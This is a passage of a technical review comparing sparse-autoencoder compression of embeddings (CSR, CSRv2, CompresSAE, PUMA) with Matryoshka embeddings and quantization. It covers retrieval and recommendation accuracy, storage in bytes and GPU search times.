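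The contrastive loss recovered 62% of what the plain SAE had lost on FiQA, but only a third on NFCorpus. The gains on Banking77 and TwentyNewsgroups are harder to attribute to the contrastive loss itself, since they may come from the labels.

Wen and colleagues also compare CSR with published Matryoshka models cut to 256 or 64 numbers, and report a 15% gain in classification accuracy over the 64-number versions, which take about as long to search. The Matryoshka models use different encoders from CSR, so the comparison mixes the quality of the compression with that of the original embeddings. At 64 numbers, for example, Nomic scored 10.22 on FiQA and Jina-V3 scored 44.18, a gap far larger than most of the differences at issue. Wen and colleagues also trained CSR on each dataset's training split before testing it on the rest. Even with that advantage, CSR scored lower on SciFact than the 256-number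 version of Stella, which reached 77.48.

In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues trained CSR on three datasets per task and tested it on three others. It again did better than the Matryoshka models, so its lead does not depend entirely on having seen the test collection. However, CSR and the Matryoshka models still used different encoders.

### CSR and Matryoshka on the same text model

Guo and colleagues removed that difference by training both methods on the same embedding model with the same data. Matryoshka training adjusted the whole model, while CSR trained only its SAE. The table shows the average score across six types of task and the nDCG@10 for retrieval alone. "Size" is the number of embedding dimensions for Matryoshka and of active features for CSR.

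| Model | Size | Matryoshka, average | CSR, average | Matryoshka, retrieval | CSR, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-Mistral-7B | 64 | 61.86 | 66.68 | 44.11 | 45.22 |
| e5-Mistral-7B | 16 | 51.93 | 62.83 | 34.33 | 34.79 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 64 | 70.54 | 71.10 | 44.13 | 51.51 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 16 | 58.89 | 64.66 | 20.40 | 35.66 |

CSR had the higher average in every row, but its retrieval results differed between the two models. On e5-Mistral-7B, its overall lead came almost entirely from other tasks, such as classification and deciding whether two texts match. On Qwen3-Embedding-4B, CSR led on retrieval by 7 points at size 64 and by 15 at size 16, even though Qwen3's developers had built Matryoshka training into the model.

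A sparse code takes more storage than a dense embedding of the same size in this table, because it stores the position of each active feature as well as its value. If a position takes as much space as a value, a code with 64 active features needs as much space as 128 dense numbers. At equal storage, CSR's lead of about one point on retrieval with e5-Mistral-7B would probably disappear. CSR would still lead on the average, since it scored 64.60 with 32 active features, which take the same space as the 64-number Matryoshka embedding it beat.

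### Images, and matching images with text

On ImageNet, Wen and colleagues used the same ResNet-50 weights as Kusupati and colleagues. They gave each of 50,000 test images the label of the training image with the nearest embedding. With the full embedding, 71.19% of these labels were correct. The table includes SVD, a standard way to reduce the number of dimensions without retraining the network.

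| Size | SVD | Matryoshka | Plain SAE | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19.14 | 62.19 | 67.14 | 67.78 |
| 16 | 46.02 | 67.91 | 68.14 | 69.17 |
| 32 | 60.78 | 69.46 | 68.91 | 70.15 |
| 64 | 67.04 | 70.17 | 69.69 | 70.94 |
| 256 | 70.67 | 70.62 | 70.35 | 71.31 |

The SVD column shows that a few fixed directions preserve little unless the network has learned to use them. An SAE preserves far more with the same number of values because it chooses the directions for each image. ResNet-50 had also learned to separate these 1,000 classes, so its embeddings probably form clusters that a few features can identify. The contrastive loss adds 0.6 to 1.3 points to the plain SAE here, much less than on FiQA.

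CSR leads Matryoshka in every row, by 5.6 points at size 8, but most of this lead also depends on not counting the space needed to store the positions of CSR's active features. With equal storage, the two methods are about equally accurate on short codes. CSR with 8 active features scored 67.78%, and a Matryoshka embedding of 16 numbers scored 67.91%. With 32 active features and 64 numbers, the scores were 70.15% and 70.17%.

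CSR's practical advantage is that it achieved its ImageNet results without changing ResNet-50, after about half an hour of training on one GPU. The same procedure also works on a better network. With stronger ResNet-50 weights, CSR reached 73.84% accuracy with 8 active features, compared with 75.19% for that network's full embedding.

Matching images with captions was harder. Wen and colleagues used a model that represents each image or text as an embedding of 512 numbers, and trained one SAE for both. They measured Recall@5, roughly how often the right match is among the first five results, on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Each table cell gives the score for finding a caption from an image, then an image from a caption. The full embedding scored 74.4 and 86.5.

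| Size | Matryoshka | Plain SAE | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 67.1 / 77.5 | 71.2 / 82.6 | 71.4 / 83.5 |
| 128 | 64.2 / 73.0 | 64.7 / 76.7 | 69.3 / 81.0 |
| 64 | 62.6 / 72.4 | 56.3 / 69.5 | 62.8 / 78.1 |

The first row is of little practical use for CSR, because storing 256 positions and 256 values takes as much space as the original 512 numbers. CSR's best result is in the second row, where 128 active features beat even the Matryoshka embedding of 256 numbers. With 64 active features, CSR matched Matryoshka on finding captions, and the plain SAE was clearly worse in both directions. Wen and colleagues found that many features died at this size despite all the remedies, to a greater degree than with images or text alone.

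Wen and colleagues emphasise that CSR trained 1.1 million parameters and Matryoshka 86 million. But that count excludes the parameters they updated earlier, when they fine-tuned the network on MS COCO for 50 epochs before freezing it, as they also did for Matryoshka. In another experiment, they trained both methods on about 3 million captioned images from outside the test collection. CSR with 256 active features then scored 61.9 and 70.1, ahead of Matryoshka's 56.9 and 65.8 but below the full embedding's 69.2 and 83.0. An SAE trained on one collection can therefore perform much worse than the full embedding on another, even when its codes are too long to save any space.

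### CompresSAE

Kasalický and colleagues work at Recombee, a company that runs recommender systems for other businesses. Some of its clients have around 100 million items, many of which no user has ever clicked on, so the system has to recommend them based on their content, using text embeddings. Recombee's method for compressing these embeddings, CompresSAE, changes the reconstruction loss and uses no contrastive loss.

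CompresSAE first scales each embedding x to length 1. The encoder is a matrix and a bias, as in CSR, but it keeps the k values that are largest in absolute terms, including negative ones. If the encoder produces (0.9, −0.8, 0.3, 0.1) and k is 2, the code is (0.9, −0.8, 0, 0), whereas TopK with ReLU would give (0.9, 0, 0.3, 0). One feature can thus represent a direction and its opposite. The decoder computes x̂ = W_dec s from the code s, with no bias, and the loss is

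1 − cos(x, x̂),

combined for reconstructions with k and 4k active features.

This loss ignores the length of the rebuilt vector, which has no effect on a search that ranks items by cosine. In the earlier example with three colour directions, the SAE rebuilt red plus green at half the correct length. The squared error was 0.25, but the cosine loss would be 0 because the direction was exactly right. An SAE trained with the cosine loss can use all its capacity to reproduce directions.

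The missing bias makes it possible to compare two rebuilt embeddings without rebuilding them. If items x and y have codes s and t, then

cos(x̂, ŷ) = sᵀKt / (√(sᵀKs) √(tᵀKt)), where K = W_decᵀW_dec.

Each entry of K is the dot product of two feature directions, which the system can compute once and store. In the earlier example, the directions for salaries and hourly wages have a cosine of 0.6, so the formula with K gives that pair a weight of 0.6. This formula takes more computation because it includes all k² pairs of active features, or 1,024 for k = 32.

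Training CompresSAE took about 100 seconds on one H100 GPU, in about 500 steps of 100,000 embeddings each. Kasalický and colleagues tested it on private data from a media company with around 100 million items. After about 15 seconds of training, it was more accurate than a Matryoshka embedding of the same size in bytes. At high compression, it matched the accuracy of Matryoshka embeddings up to four times as large. Comparing rebuilt embeddings gave the best accuracy for a given size. The code is public, but the data is private, so other researchers can't repeat the test on the same data.

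Another test suggests that recommender embeddings suit SAEs well. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) applies an SAE to the user embeddings of a recommender trained to match vectors by cosine similarity. With 32 active features, the reconstructed embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with the originals and kept 94% of the recommender's nDCG@20.

### The online test at Recombee

Recombee also tested CompresSAE on real users. It gave groups of about 8.5 million users recommendations based on different embeddings, one per group. The system used the embedding only to select candidate items, which later stages ranked. Recombee compared the groups' click-through rates, the share of recommendations that users clicked on. The baseline was SBERT, an older text model that Recombee had been using.

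| Embedding | Numbers stored per item | Change in click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 512 | baseline |
| Nomic, full | 768 | +4.86% |
| Nomic, Matryoshka | 64 | +1.89% |
| Nomic, CompresSAE | 32 values and 32 positions | +3.44% |

The percentages are relative to SBERT. For every 10,000 clicks with SBERT, the same number of recommendations would bring 10,486 with the full Nomic embedding, 10,344 with CompresSAE and 10,189 with Matryoshka. CompresSAE therefore brought 1.35% fewer clicks than the full embedding and 1.52% more than Matryoshka. The difference from Matryoshka was statistically significant.

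This comparison is fairer than most of those for CSR, because both compressed versions start from the same encoder and take up the same 256 bytes per item. It also measures clicks, which businesses care about, but they are an indirect measure of retrieval quality because later ranking stages can hide some of the errors in the first selection. Recombee ran the test itself, on its own method and platform, and nobody else has the data. The test also had no version with CSR, a plain SAE or PCA, so it doesn't show whether the cosine loss matters or whether any SAE would have done as well.

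Vančura and colleagues, including researchers from Recombee, have since trained sparse embeddings directly on records of user interactions instead of compressing dense ones (*Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, 2026). Embeddings up to 10 times smaller were as accurate as the dense ones, and embeddings 100 times smaller lost 2.5% in accuracy.

### Other compressors at equal memory

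An SAE should also be compared with simpler compressors that get the same memory and the same training data. Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026), in *PUMA*, did this for embeddings of images, texts and combinations of the two, such as a photograph of a dress with the request "in red". Their TopK SAE combines ideas from both earlier methods. It has a cosine reconstruction loss like that of CompresSAE and a contrastive loss on the codes, but each query's match is the image it should find. A further term,

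(z_q·z_d − q·d)²,

penalises any difference between the dot product of two codes and that of the original embeddings q and d.

With k = 128 to 160 active features, this SAE did better than both PCA and a dense autoencoder, each reduced to 2k numbers to match its memory. The dense autoencoder had the same training data and retrieval losses, so the SAE's accuracy did not come only from training on the right kind of data. The SAE also did better than a version without the decoder and reconstruction loss, which suggests that training it to reconstruct the embedding helps even when the system searches only the codes.

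Across three embedding models and five collections, the SAE scored higher than the original embeddings in 7 of 15 cases and lower in 8, usually by a small margin. On Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, it raised nDCG@10 from 0.424 to 0.436 on CIRR, a set of photographs with requested changes, and from 0.079 to 0.114 on a fashion collection. Its score was about the same as the original on two other collections and fell from 0.226 to 0.217 on news photographs. The increases probably came from training the SAE on each collection's own pairs, which the original embeddings were not trained on.

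Attimonelli and colleagues also looked at why some codes failed. In some cases, ReLU left fewer than k features above zero, so raising k could not add information. In others, enough features were active, but they did not preserve the original ranking.

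## Codes with very few active features, and unfreezing the encoder

CSR loses accuracy quickly when fewer than about eight features are active. On the text model e5-Mistral-7B, its average score over 41 datasets is 66.68 with 64 active features, 58.19 with 8, 52.94 with 4 and 44.17 with 2. CSRv2, the follow-up by Guo and colleagues, is designed to make codes with two or four active features usable. It changes how the SAE is trained, and its full version also changes the embedding model, which CSR leaves frozen.

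### Why features die at k = 2

TopK trains only the features it selects, so a smaller k leaves more of the dictionary untrained at each step. For e5-Mistral-7B, Guo and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on batches of 128 texts. Each step could therefore train at most 64 × 128 = 8,192 features, or half the dictionary, at k = 64, but at most 256, or 1.6%, at k = 2. CSR's second reconstruction, which uses 4k features per text, raises the limit at k = 2 to 6%.

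On ImageNet embeddings, Guo and colleagues found that about 70% of CSR's features were dead at k = 4 and 90% at k = 2. Dead features are especially harmful in such short codes. For example, 8,192 features can form 33.6 million different pairs, but only about 335,000 if 90% of the features are dead.

The auxiliary loss that CSR adopts from Gao and colleagues removes almost all dead features at ordinary values of k, but it does little at k = 2. This is likely because a revived feature must still score higher than all but one of the live features on some input to become active.

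### Lowering k during training

CSRv2 therefore starts with a larger k and lowers it step by step, which Guo and colleagues call k-annealing. At step t of T, the number of active features is

kₜ = (1 − t/T) × 64 + (t/T) × k,

where k is the final number. For k = 2, the SAE starts with 64 active features, has 33 halfway through the schedule and reaches 2 after 70% of training. It spends the remaining 30% at k = 2. Most features thus learn something before the competition becomes severe.

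Makhzani and Frey used the same remedy in 2013. The schedule adds almost no training time, since the SAE for the retrieval datasets took 643 seconds to train with it and 639 without it.

Guo and colleagues also tried training on the sum of the reconstruction errors for six fixed values of k, from 2 to 64. This nearly doubled the training time and gave a retrieval score of 24.18 at k = 2, compared with 31.58 for the gradual schedule. The exact shape of the schedule mattered much less.

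### Training on matching pairs

The second change is to the contrastive loss. Where CSR's printed formula treats each item as its own match, CSRv2 uses a supervised sparse contrastive loss:

L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ Σₚ exp(zᵢ·zₚ) / (Σₚ exp(zᵢ·zₚ) + Σₘ exp(zᵢ·zₘ)) ].

Here B is the batch size, zᵢ is the code of item i, p runs over the items that match i, and m runs over those that do not. In retrieval, a query matches its relevant documents. In classification and clustering, items match if they have the same label.

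Suppose a query, a relevant passage and an irrelevant one each have two active features of value 1. The loss is 0.31 if the query shares one feature with the relevant passage and none with the irrelevant one, and 1.31 if the reverse is true. The SAE therefore learns to use its two active slots for features that matching texts share.

The original CSR experiments already used labels for classification and clustering, but Guo and colleagues trained the CSR baseline in their CSRv2 tests without them. The gain from adding labels therefore comes partly from how they set up the baseline.

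### What each change contributes

The full version of CSRv2 also fine-tunes the embedding model. Guo and colleagues apply the TopK rule directly to the model's output at many values of k and train with InfoNCE, so the model learns to put the important information into a few large numbers. They use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. The SAE then takes the adapted model's embeddings as input.

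The table shows the average score on e5-Mistral-7B as they add each change to CSR.

| Active features | CSR | With k lowered gradually | With matching pairs | With both | With both and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 66.68 | 67.35 | 67.32 | 67.58 | 68.08 |
| 8 | 58.19 | 58.79 | 60.05 | 61.53 | 63.76 |
| 4 | 52.94 | 54.55 | 56.36 | 58.62 | 61.01 |
| 2 | 44.17 | 45.33 | 49.05 | 53.25 | 58.34 |

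Guo and colleagues report 69.99 for the full embedding. The table's averages weight each of the 41 datasets equally, which gives the full embedding 69.44. CSRv2 at k = 2 is about 11 points below that score, and CSR is 25 points below it.

At k = 2, the gradual schedule adds 1.2 points by itself and matching pairs add 4.9, but together they add 9.1. The schedule removes most of the dead features, so dead features alone do not explain CSR's poor accuracy. Extra live features seem to help much more when the loss also trains them to represent something useful for the task.

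Bouchacourt and Brison found something similar in their medical search SAEs at higher values of k. With Gemini embeddings, 14% of the features were dead at k = 128 and 29% at k = 64. Adding the auxiliary loss at k = 64 reduced dead features from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216, but retrieval was no better and sometimes worse.

Guo and colleagues trained on the training splits of the datasets they tested on, separately for each type of task. The gains from labels may therefore be smaller on a new collection, as the gains from Bouchacourt and Brison's retrieval loss were.

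CSRv2 still fails at k = 1, where its average is 42.43. The cosine between two such codes is 1 if they share their only feature and 0 otherwise. A search can therefore find the documents that share the query's feature but cannot rank them.

### Retrieval suffers most

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives the results of the fine-tuned CSRv2 on Qwen3-Embedding-4B.

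| Task | Full embedding | k = 64 | k = 16 | k = 4 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 85.79 | 84.28 | 82.03 | 80.20 | 76.22 |
| Clustering | 55.27 | 54.57 | 53.86 | 48.27 | 46.02 |
| Reranking a short list | 72.03 | 71.64 | 69.89 | 62.98 | 59.52 |
| Retrieval | 58.37 | 55.64 | 45.09 | 29.71 | 23.93 |

At k = 2, classification keeps 89% of its original score and retrieval keeps 41%. A rough calculation suggests that retrieval loses so much because most documents share no active features with the query. The SAE for this model has 10,240 features. If a million documents used them all equally, each feature would be active on about 200 documents, and a query with two active features would share one with about 400. The rest would have a similarity of exactly zero, so the search could find an answer among them only by chance.

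Fine distinctions between labels are also hard to preserve. In a separate test on Banking77, a classifier using CSRv2 codes with k = 2 picked the correct question type out of 77 only 17% of the time, but the correct group out of eight broader ones 88% of the time. The 17% is hard to reconcile with the classification average of 76.22, which includes Banking77, so the two tests probably used different training. This doesn't affect the comparison between broad and narrow classes, because both accuracies come from the same test.

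The drop in retrieval quality also depends on the embedding model. On e5-Mistral-7B, CSRv2 at k = 2 scored 37.48, or 76% of the full embedding's 49.35. Guo and colleagues do not explain why the drop was so much larger on Qwen3.

### What fine-tuning the encoder adds

Fine-tuning helps little at moderate code lengths. On e5-Mistral-7B, it raises the average by 0.5 points at k = 64 and by 5.1 at k = 2. It helps retrieval with Qwen3 more, raising the score from 53.22 to 55.64 at k = 64 and from 39.09 to 45.09 at k = 16. On ImageNet, fine-tuning ResNet-50 raises accuracy at k = 16 only from 69.71% to 70.06%.

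Fine-tuning seems to produce these gains by making the embeddings easier to express with a few features, not by improving the embedding model overall. When fine-tuned CSRv2 used as many active features as the original embedding has numbers, it scored about the same as the original on both text models.

Fine-tuning also helps one encoder serve several collections. With the encoder frozen, an SAE trained on several datasets at once did worse than SAEs trained on one dataset each, and fine-tuning the encoder recovered most of this loss. An engineer who searches only one collection may therefore gain less from fine-tuning.

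Some of the benefit of fine-tuning the encoder carries over to new texts. Guo and colleagues tested Qwen3 codes on medical texts and novels absent from the training data, in a question-answering system that uses a graph of facts to help retrieve passages. With eight active features, the average retrieval score on the medical texts was 48.23 with the frozen encoder and 50.61 with the fine-tuned one, compared with 61.29 for full embeddings. On the novels, the corresponding scores were 49.79, 57.26 and 63.72.

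### The cost of changing the encoder

Like Matryoshka training, fine-tuning the encoder means that the owner of a database has to embed every document again. Guo and colleagues took about 44 hours to encode a million documents with Qwen3-Embedding-4B, and computing the sparse codes added about 20 seconds. At these rates, encoding 100 million documents again would take about half a year, while converting their stored embeddings would take about half an hour. Guo and colleagues leave encoding out of their efficiency comparison because a collection needs it only once. That is reasonable for a new index, but the owner of an existing one would have to encode the collection a second time.

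In *When the Bill Falls*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ways to keep using an old index after changing the embedding model. One is an adapter, a learned function that translates the new model's queries into the old model's space. When they replaced a small model, MiniLM, with the better bge-base, the best of five types of adapter reached 64% of the new model's recall, compared with 94.7% for keeping the old model.

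Another option is to retrieve candidates from the old index, encode them with the new model and rank them again. Recall came within 0.0023 of the new model's 0.8805, but serving the test queries required encoding 26.4% of the collection. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reusing the old index only postpones encoding the full collection, because the owner must encode every document before retiring the index. They studied changes from one model to another and did not test LoRA-tuned copies. Such a copy may stay closer to its original, which could make adapters more accurate.

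Fine-tuning also affects how the features can be interpreted, because an SAE trained on the new embeddings describes the fine-tuned model rather than the original. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on the image embeddings of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and then fine-tuned CLIP to classify images. After fine-tuning, the share of variance that the SAE failed to explain rose from 0.22 to 1.28. A value above 1 means that a constant vector would have been a better guess than the SAE's reconstruction. Only 19% of the original features were still active on the same images.

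Penalising changes to the embeddings during fine-tuning kept the unexplained share at 0.23, but only 67% of the features stayed the same. An SAE can therefore still reconstruct a model's embeddings accurately when the model uses noticeably different features. CSRv2's LoRA training may change a model less than ordinary fine-tuning changed CLIP, but Guo and colleagues do not report how many features it preserves.

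Morelli and colleagues propose using the original SAE to control the fine-tuning. If Δr is the change in an image's embedding, Δs the change in its sparse code and W the SAE's decoder, one term in their loss is

‖Δr − WΔs‖².

One fine-tuning loss penalises any change that the existing features cannot express. A second term penalises features that were inactive on the image before fine-tuning. The model then adapts mainly by changing the strengths of features it already uses. The loss is meant to keep image classifiers accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images. A similar loss might let engineers fine-tune an encoder for short codes while keeping its features recognisable.

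### Keeping a multimodal encoder frozen

PUMA, Attimonelli and colleagues' method for image and text embeddings, lowers k gradually, as in CSRv2, but keeps the encoder frozen. Its SAE trains for 40,000 steps mainly to preserve the embeddings and their similarities, then for 5,000 steps mainly on retrieval. With 128 to 160 active features, its codes for Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B were about as accurate as the original embeddings, or more accurate.

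The same SAE can produce shorter codes if the system keeps fewer features at search time. On CIRR, where the queries are photographs with requested changes, the original embeddings have an nDCG@10 of 0.424. The codes score 0.418 with 64 active features, 0.374 with 32 and 0.313 with 16. With 16 features, PUMA keeps 74% of the original score on CIRR and 54% on FashionIQ. The frozen version of CSRv2 kept 67% of Qwen3's text retrieval score with the same number. The models and tasks differ, but in each case retrieval with a frozen encoder works well with 64 features and much worse with 16. PUMA might do better with 16 if its SAE were trained to produce codes that short.

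PUMA also shows that an SAE can work well with most of its dictionary unused. Fewer than 500 of its 32,768 features were ever active on any of the three collections that Attimonelli and colleagues checked. With 128 active at a time, 481 features still allow an enormous number of combinations, but with two active they would allow only about 115,000. The auxiliary loss was still important, since removing it lowered nDCG@10 on CIRR from 0.433 to 0.398, more than removing any other part of the training they tested.

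A larger frozen encoder was not always easier to compress. On CIRR, the SAE for the 8B version of the model had only about 167 features above zero on an average input, and 18% of inputs had fewer than the 160 that the code can hold. With another model, RZenEmbed, every news photograph had at least 160 features above zero, but the score still fell from 0.393 to 0.359. Fine-tuning the encoder might help in either case, but Attimonelli and colleagues did not try it.

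### Learning sparse embeddings from the start

A third option is to learn an embedding for each item directly from users' behaviour, as many recommender systems do, so that there is no pretrained encoder to freeze or fine-tune. Vančura and Alves modified ELSA, a recommender that sums the embeddings of the items a user has interacted with and recommends the items most similar to that sum. During training, their version keeps only the k numbers with the largest absolute values in each item's embedding and rescales the result to length 1. In the main experiments, k starts at 4,096 and is lowered gradually, for the same reason as in CSRv2.

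They compared this with training dense ELSA embeddings and then compressing them with CompresSAE. The table gives nDCG@100 at equal storage. An embedding of 1,024 bytes holds 128 active features or 256 dense numbers, and one of 64 bytes holds 8 or 16.

| Dataset | Bytes per item | Short dense embedding | Compressed afterwards | Sparse from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodbooks | 1,024 | 0.433 | 0.436 | 0.491 |
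| Goodbooks | 64 | 0.270 | 0.408 | 0.469 |
| MovieLens | 1,024 | 0.420 | 0.391 | 0.427 |
| MovieLens | 64 | 0.339 | 0.353 | 0.379 |
| Netflix | 1,024 | 0.376 | 0.341 | 0.393 |
| Netflix | 64 | 0.307 | 0.314 | 0.357 |

Sparse training was the most accurate in every row, and at 1,024 bytes it came close to the full dense embeddings, which scored 0.489, 0.429 and 0.395. At the same size, the SAE did worse than a short dense embedding on MovieLens and Netflix. The research group overlaps with the one that developed CompresSAE, so the SAE's poor results are unlikely to be due to unfamiliarity with the method.

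The test was still hard for an SAE, which had only about 10,000 to 21,000 items in each of these catalogues to learn from, compared with around 100 million in Recombee's commercial catalogue. CompresSAE is also trained only to reconstruct embeddings. Further training on users' interactions, similar to PUMA's training on pairs of queries and images, might close part of the gap.

Embeddings learned only from user behaviour don't work for a new item that nobody has clicked on. Meehan and Pauwels (2026), in *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation*, therefore start from features that frozen networks extract from each item's text, images, audio or video. They train a small network to turn these features into sparse embeddings that are similar when the same users like the items. This network learns from users' preferences instead of learning to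 reconstruct the features.

On four datasets, nDCG@20 for new items was 16.6% to 75.5% higher with these embeddings than with dense methods using comparable storage. Meehan and Pauwels attribute part of this gain to the zeros in the sparse embeddings. For example, someone who listens to both pop and classical music has a user vector that mixes the two. With dense embeddings, every pop song in that person's history slightly changes the score of a new symphony, and these small effects add up. Sparse embeddings of unrelated items usually share no active features, so the pop songs usually contribute nothing to the symphony's score.

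## What a sparse code costs in storage and search time

Published results for CSR and CSRv2 mostly compare a sparse code with k active features to a dense embedding of k numbers, although the two differ in storage and search time.

### Bytes per document

In the main CSR experiments on text, an NV-Embed-V2 embedding of 4,096 numbers takes 8,192 bytes at 16 bits each. The sparse code stores the position and value of each active feature. A position in the SAE's dictionary of 16,384 features needs 14 bits, so it fits in two bytes, and a 16-bit value takes another two. A code with 32 active features therefore takes 32 × 4 = 128 bytes. For 100 million documents, the codes take 12.8 gigabytes, compared with 819 gigabytes for the original embeddings.

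| What the system stores for each document | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Full embedding, 16 bits per number | 8,192 |
| Full embedding, 8 bits per number | 4,096 |
| Full embedding, 1 bit per number | 512 |
| 32 active features, 16-bit positions and values | 128 |
| First 64 numbers of a Matryoshka embedding, 16 bits | 128 |
| First 128 numbers of a Matryoshka embedding, 8 bits | 128 |

Lower precision favours dense embeddings, because a sparse code also has to store the positions of its values, which can't be rounded. With 8-bit values and 14-bit positions, the code takes 88 bytes, the same as a dense embedding of 88 numbers at 8 bits each.

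Positions can still be packed more tightly, since their order carries no information. The number of bits needed to identify one set of 32 features out of 16,384 is

log₂ C(16,384, 32) ≈ 32 × 14 − log₂(32!) ≈ 448 − 118 = 330,

where C(16,384, 32) is the number of such sets. That is about 41 bytes instead of 64, and it would shrink the whole code to about 105 bytes. The system would then have to unpack the positions before it could compare codes, which takes time.

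When much of the dictionary goes unused, as in PUMA, a simpler way to save space is to renumber only the features in use. Attimonelli and colleagues have at most 497 of these, so they could store each position in 9 bits instead of 32. With 128 active features and 32-bit values, this would reduce a code from 1,024 bytes to 656 without changing any score.

### Rounding the numbers instead

Quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits, is a strong alternative because its first steps barely affect retrieval quality. Attimonelli and colleagues found that going from 32 bits to 16 or 8 changed the nDCG@10 of their dense embeddings by at most 0.001. They report that their SAE reduces storage by 8 to 16 times relative to 32-bit embeddings, but an 8-bit embedding from their smaller Qwen model takes 2,048 bytes, only about three times the size of the 656-byte code. Rounding the code's values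 to 8 bits as well would reduce it to 272 bytes, but they did not test how this affects accuracy.

Quantization also combines well with Matryoshka embeddings. In *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization*, keeping an eighth of the numbers at 8 bits each preserved 94.4% of the original performance, averaged over 38 text tasks. For an embedding of 1,024 numbers, this again comes to 128 bytes. But retrieval lost far more than the other tasks. Using one bit per number was significantly worse in every type of task.

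The accuracy lost to one-bit storage also depends on the size of the collection. *CoRECT* (Caspari, Dinzinger and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of relevant passages that appeared in the top 100 results. With 10,000 passages, one-bit storage lowered this share by 0.5 points for the Jina V3 model and 1.4 points for Snowflake V1. With 100 million passages, the losses were 2.8 and 18.5 points. At the same compression ratio, quantization preserved more accuracy than truncation. Neither benchmark includes SAEs, but the effect of collection size is a reason for caution about them too, because NFCorpus, one of CSR's three main retrieval tests, has fewer than 10,000 documents.

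Product quantization can use less than one bit per number. It cuts each embedding into pieces, for example 8 pieces of 512 numbers each, and sorts the pieces at each position into 256 clusters. It stores only the cluster that each piece belongs to, which takes one byte per piece, or 8 bytes for the whole embedding. For each query, the system computes a table of dot products between each query piece and the 256 cluster centres at its position. A document's score is the sum of 8 entries from this table, one for each piece.

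### The comparison at 64 and 128 bits

In an appendix, Guo and colleagues compare CSRv2 with quantized Matryoshka embeddings at what they call a fixed memory cost. Their bit counts include the values in a CSRv2 code but not the positions. The table adds 14 bits for each position.

| Method | Stated bits | Bits with positions | Classification | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRv2, 2 active, 32-bit values | 64 | 92 | 71.59 | 41.29 | 37.48 |
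| CSRv2, 4 active, 16-bit values | 64 | 120 | 73.05 | 42.46 | 38.19 |
| CSRv2, 64 active, 1-bit values | 64 | 960 | 74.12 | 44.53 | 40.28 |
| Matryoshka, 1 bit per number | 64 | 64 | 64.48 | 40.04 | 27.61 |
| Matryoshka, 1 bit per number | 128 | 128 | 72.54 | 44.37 | 29.15 |
| Matryoshka, product quantization | 128 | 128 | 68.42 | 41.58 | 25.61 |

The fairest comparison is between CSRv2 with four active features, which takes 120 bits, and the one-bit Matryoshka embedding of 128 bits. At nearly equal size, CSRv2 still leads by 9 points on retrieval and half a point on classification, but trails by 2 points on clustering.

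Guo and colleagues also conclude that adding active features often helps more than storing precise values, and that one-bit codes offer the best trade-off. This holds only if storing the features' positions takes no space. Going from 2 active features to 64 makes the code ten times as large, and the positions alone would take about 600 bits even with perfect packing. A 64-number Matryoshka embedding stored at 8 bits per number would take only 512 bits. At full precision, that embedding scored 44.11 on retrieval with the same model, nearly 4 points more than the one-bit code. It was also better on clustering, though much worse on classification.

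Product quantization did badly here on Matryoshka embeddings and on CSRv2 codes, where it scored 21.76 on retrieval at 64 bits. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because it gives every piece of the vector the same number of bits, while a Matryoshka embedding concentrates its information in its first dimensions.

Standard product quantization is no longer the strongest alternative to SAE codes. *VQ-bench* (2026) tested 14 quantizers on five sets of embeddings and found that EDEN and an extended version of RaBitQ performed most consistently. Both rotate the vectors at random before rounding them, which spreads the information evenly over the coordinates. In *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026), RaBitQ was more accurate and faster than product quantization on Snowflake embeddings at every size tested. Comparing SAE codes with these newer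 quantizers, and counting the bytes used to store the positions of nonzero entries, would be more informative than any existing comparison.

### Why fewer multiplications save less time than expected

A dot product between two dense d-dimensional vectors takes d multiplications, while one between two sparse codes takes one multiplication for each feature active in both. If each code's k active features are drawn uniformly and independently from a dictionary of size h, two codes share k²/h features on average. For k = 32 and h = 16,384, this average is 1/16, so most pairs need no multiplications.

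Wen and colleagues counted the multiplications needed to search 1.3 million images with 512 queries. Sparse codes with two active features and a dictionary of 8,192 needed about 320,000, as the formula predicts. Dense embeddings of two numbers needed 1.3 billion, about 4,000 times as many. Doubling the dictionary size halved the count for sparse codes.

Search doesn't become 4,000 times faster, because multiplication takes little of the time. The GPU still has to read the positions and find the matches. Sharma (2026) explains in *GPUSparse* that sparse scoring does one multiplication and one addition for every eight bytes it reads, so memory speed limits how fast it runs. GPU threads also run in groups of 32 that work best when they read neighbouring addresses and follow the same steps. Unlike dense multiplication, matching irregular lists of positions doesn't fit this pattern.

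Starting an operation on a GPU also takes a fixed amount of time. When Sharma scored each query term with a separate operation, a batch of 500 queries required starting about 64,000 operations, and the total time stayed about the same as the collection grew. Combining the operations into one removed this overhead.

Wen and colleagues attribute the differences in their timings to two NVIDIA libraries. They describe cuBLAS, the dense library, as highly optimised but slow to launch, and cuSPARSE, the sparse one, as lighter but less optimised for small k. Another likely factor is the size of the output. Dense multiplication of 512 queries with a million documents produces 512 million scores, or 2 gigabytes at four bytes each. Writing them takes about 0.6 milliseconds even at an H100's full memory bandwidth. A sparse routine can leave out scores of zero.

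### The measured speedups

Guo and colleagues timed searches of a million documents in batches of 512 queries. The table gives their times in milliseconds.

| Numbers or active features | Matryoshka | CSRv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.402 | 0.227 |
| 4 | 1.428 | 0.370 |
| 8 | 1.571 | 0.633 |
| 16 | 1.748 | 0.797 |
| 64 | 3.972 | 3.217 |
| 4,096 | 68.522 | 45.722 |

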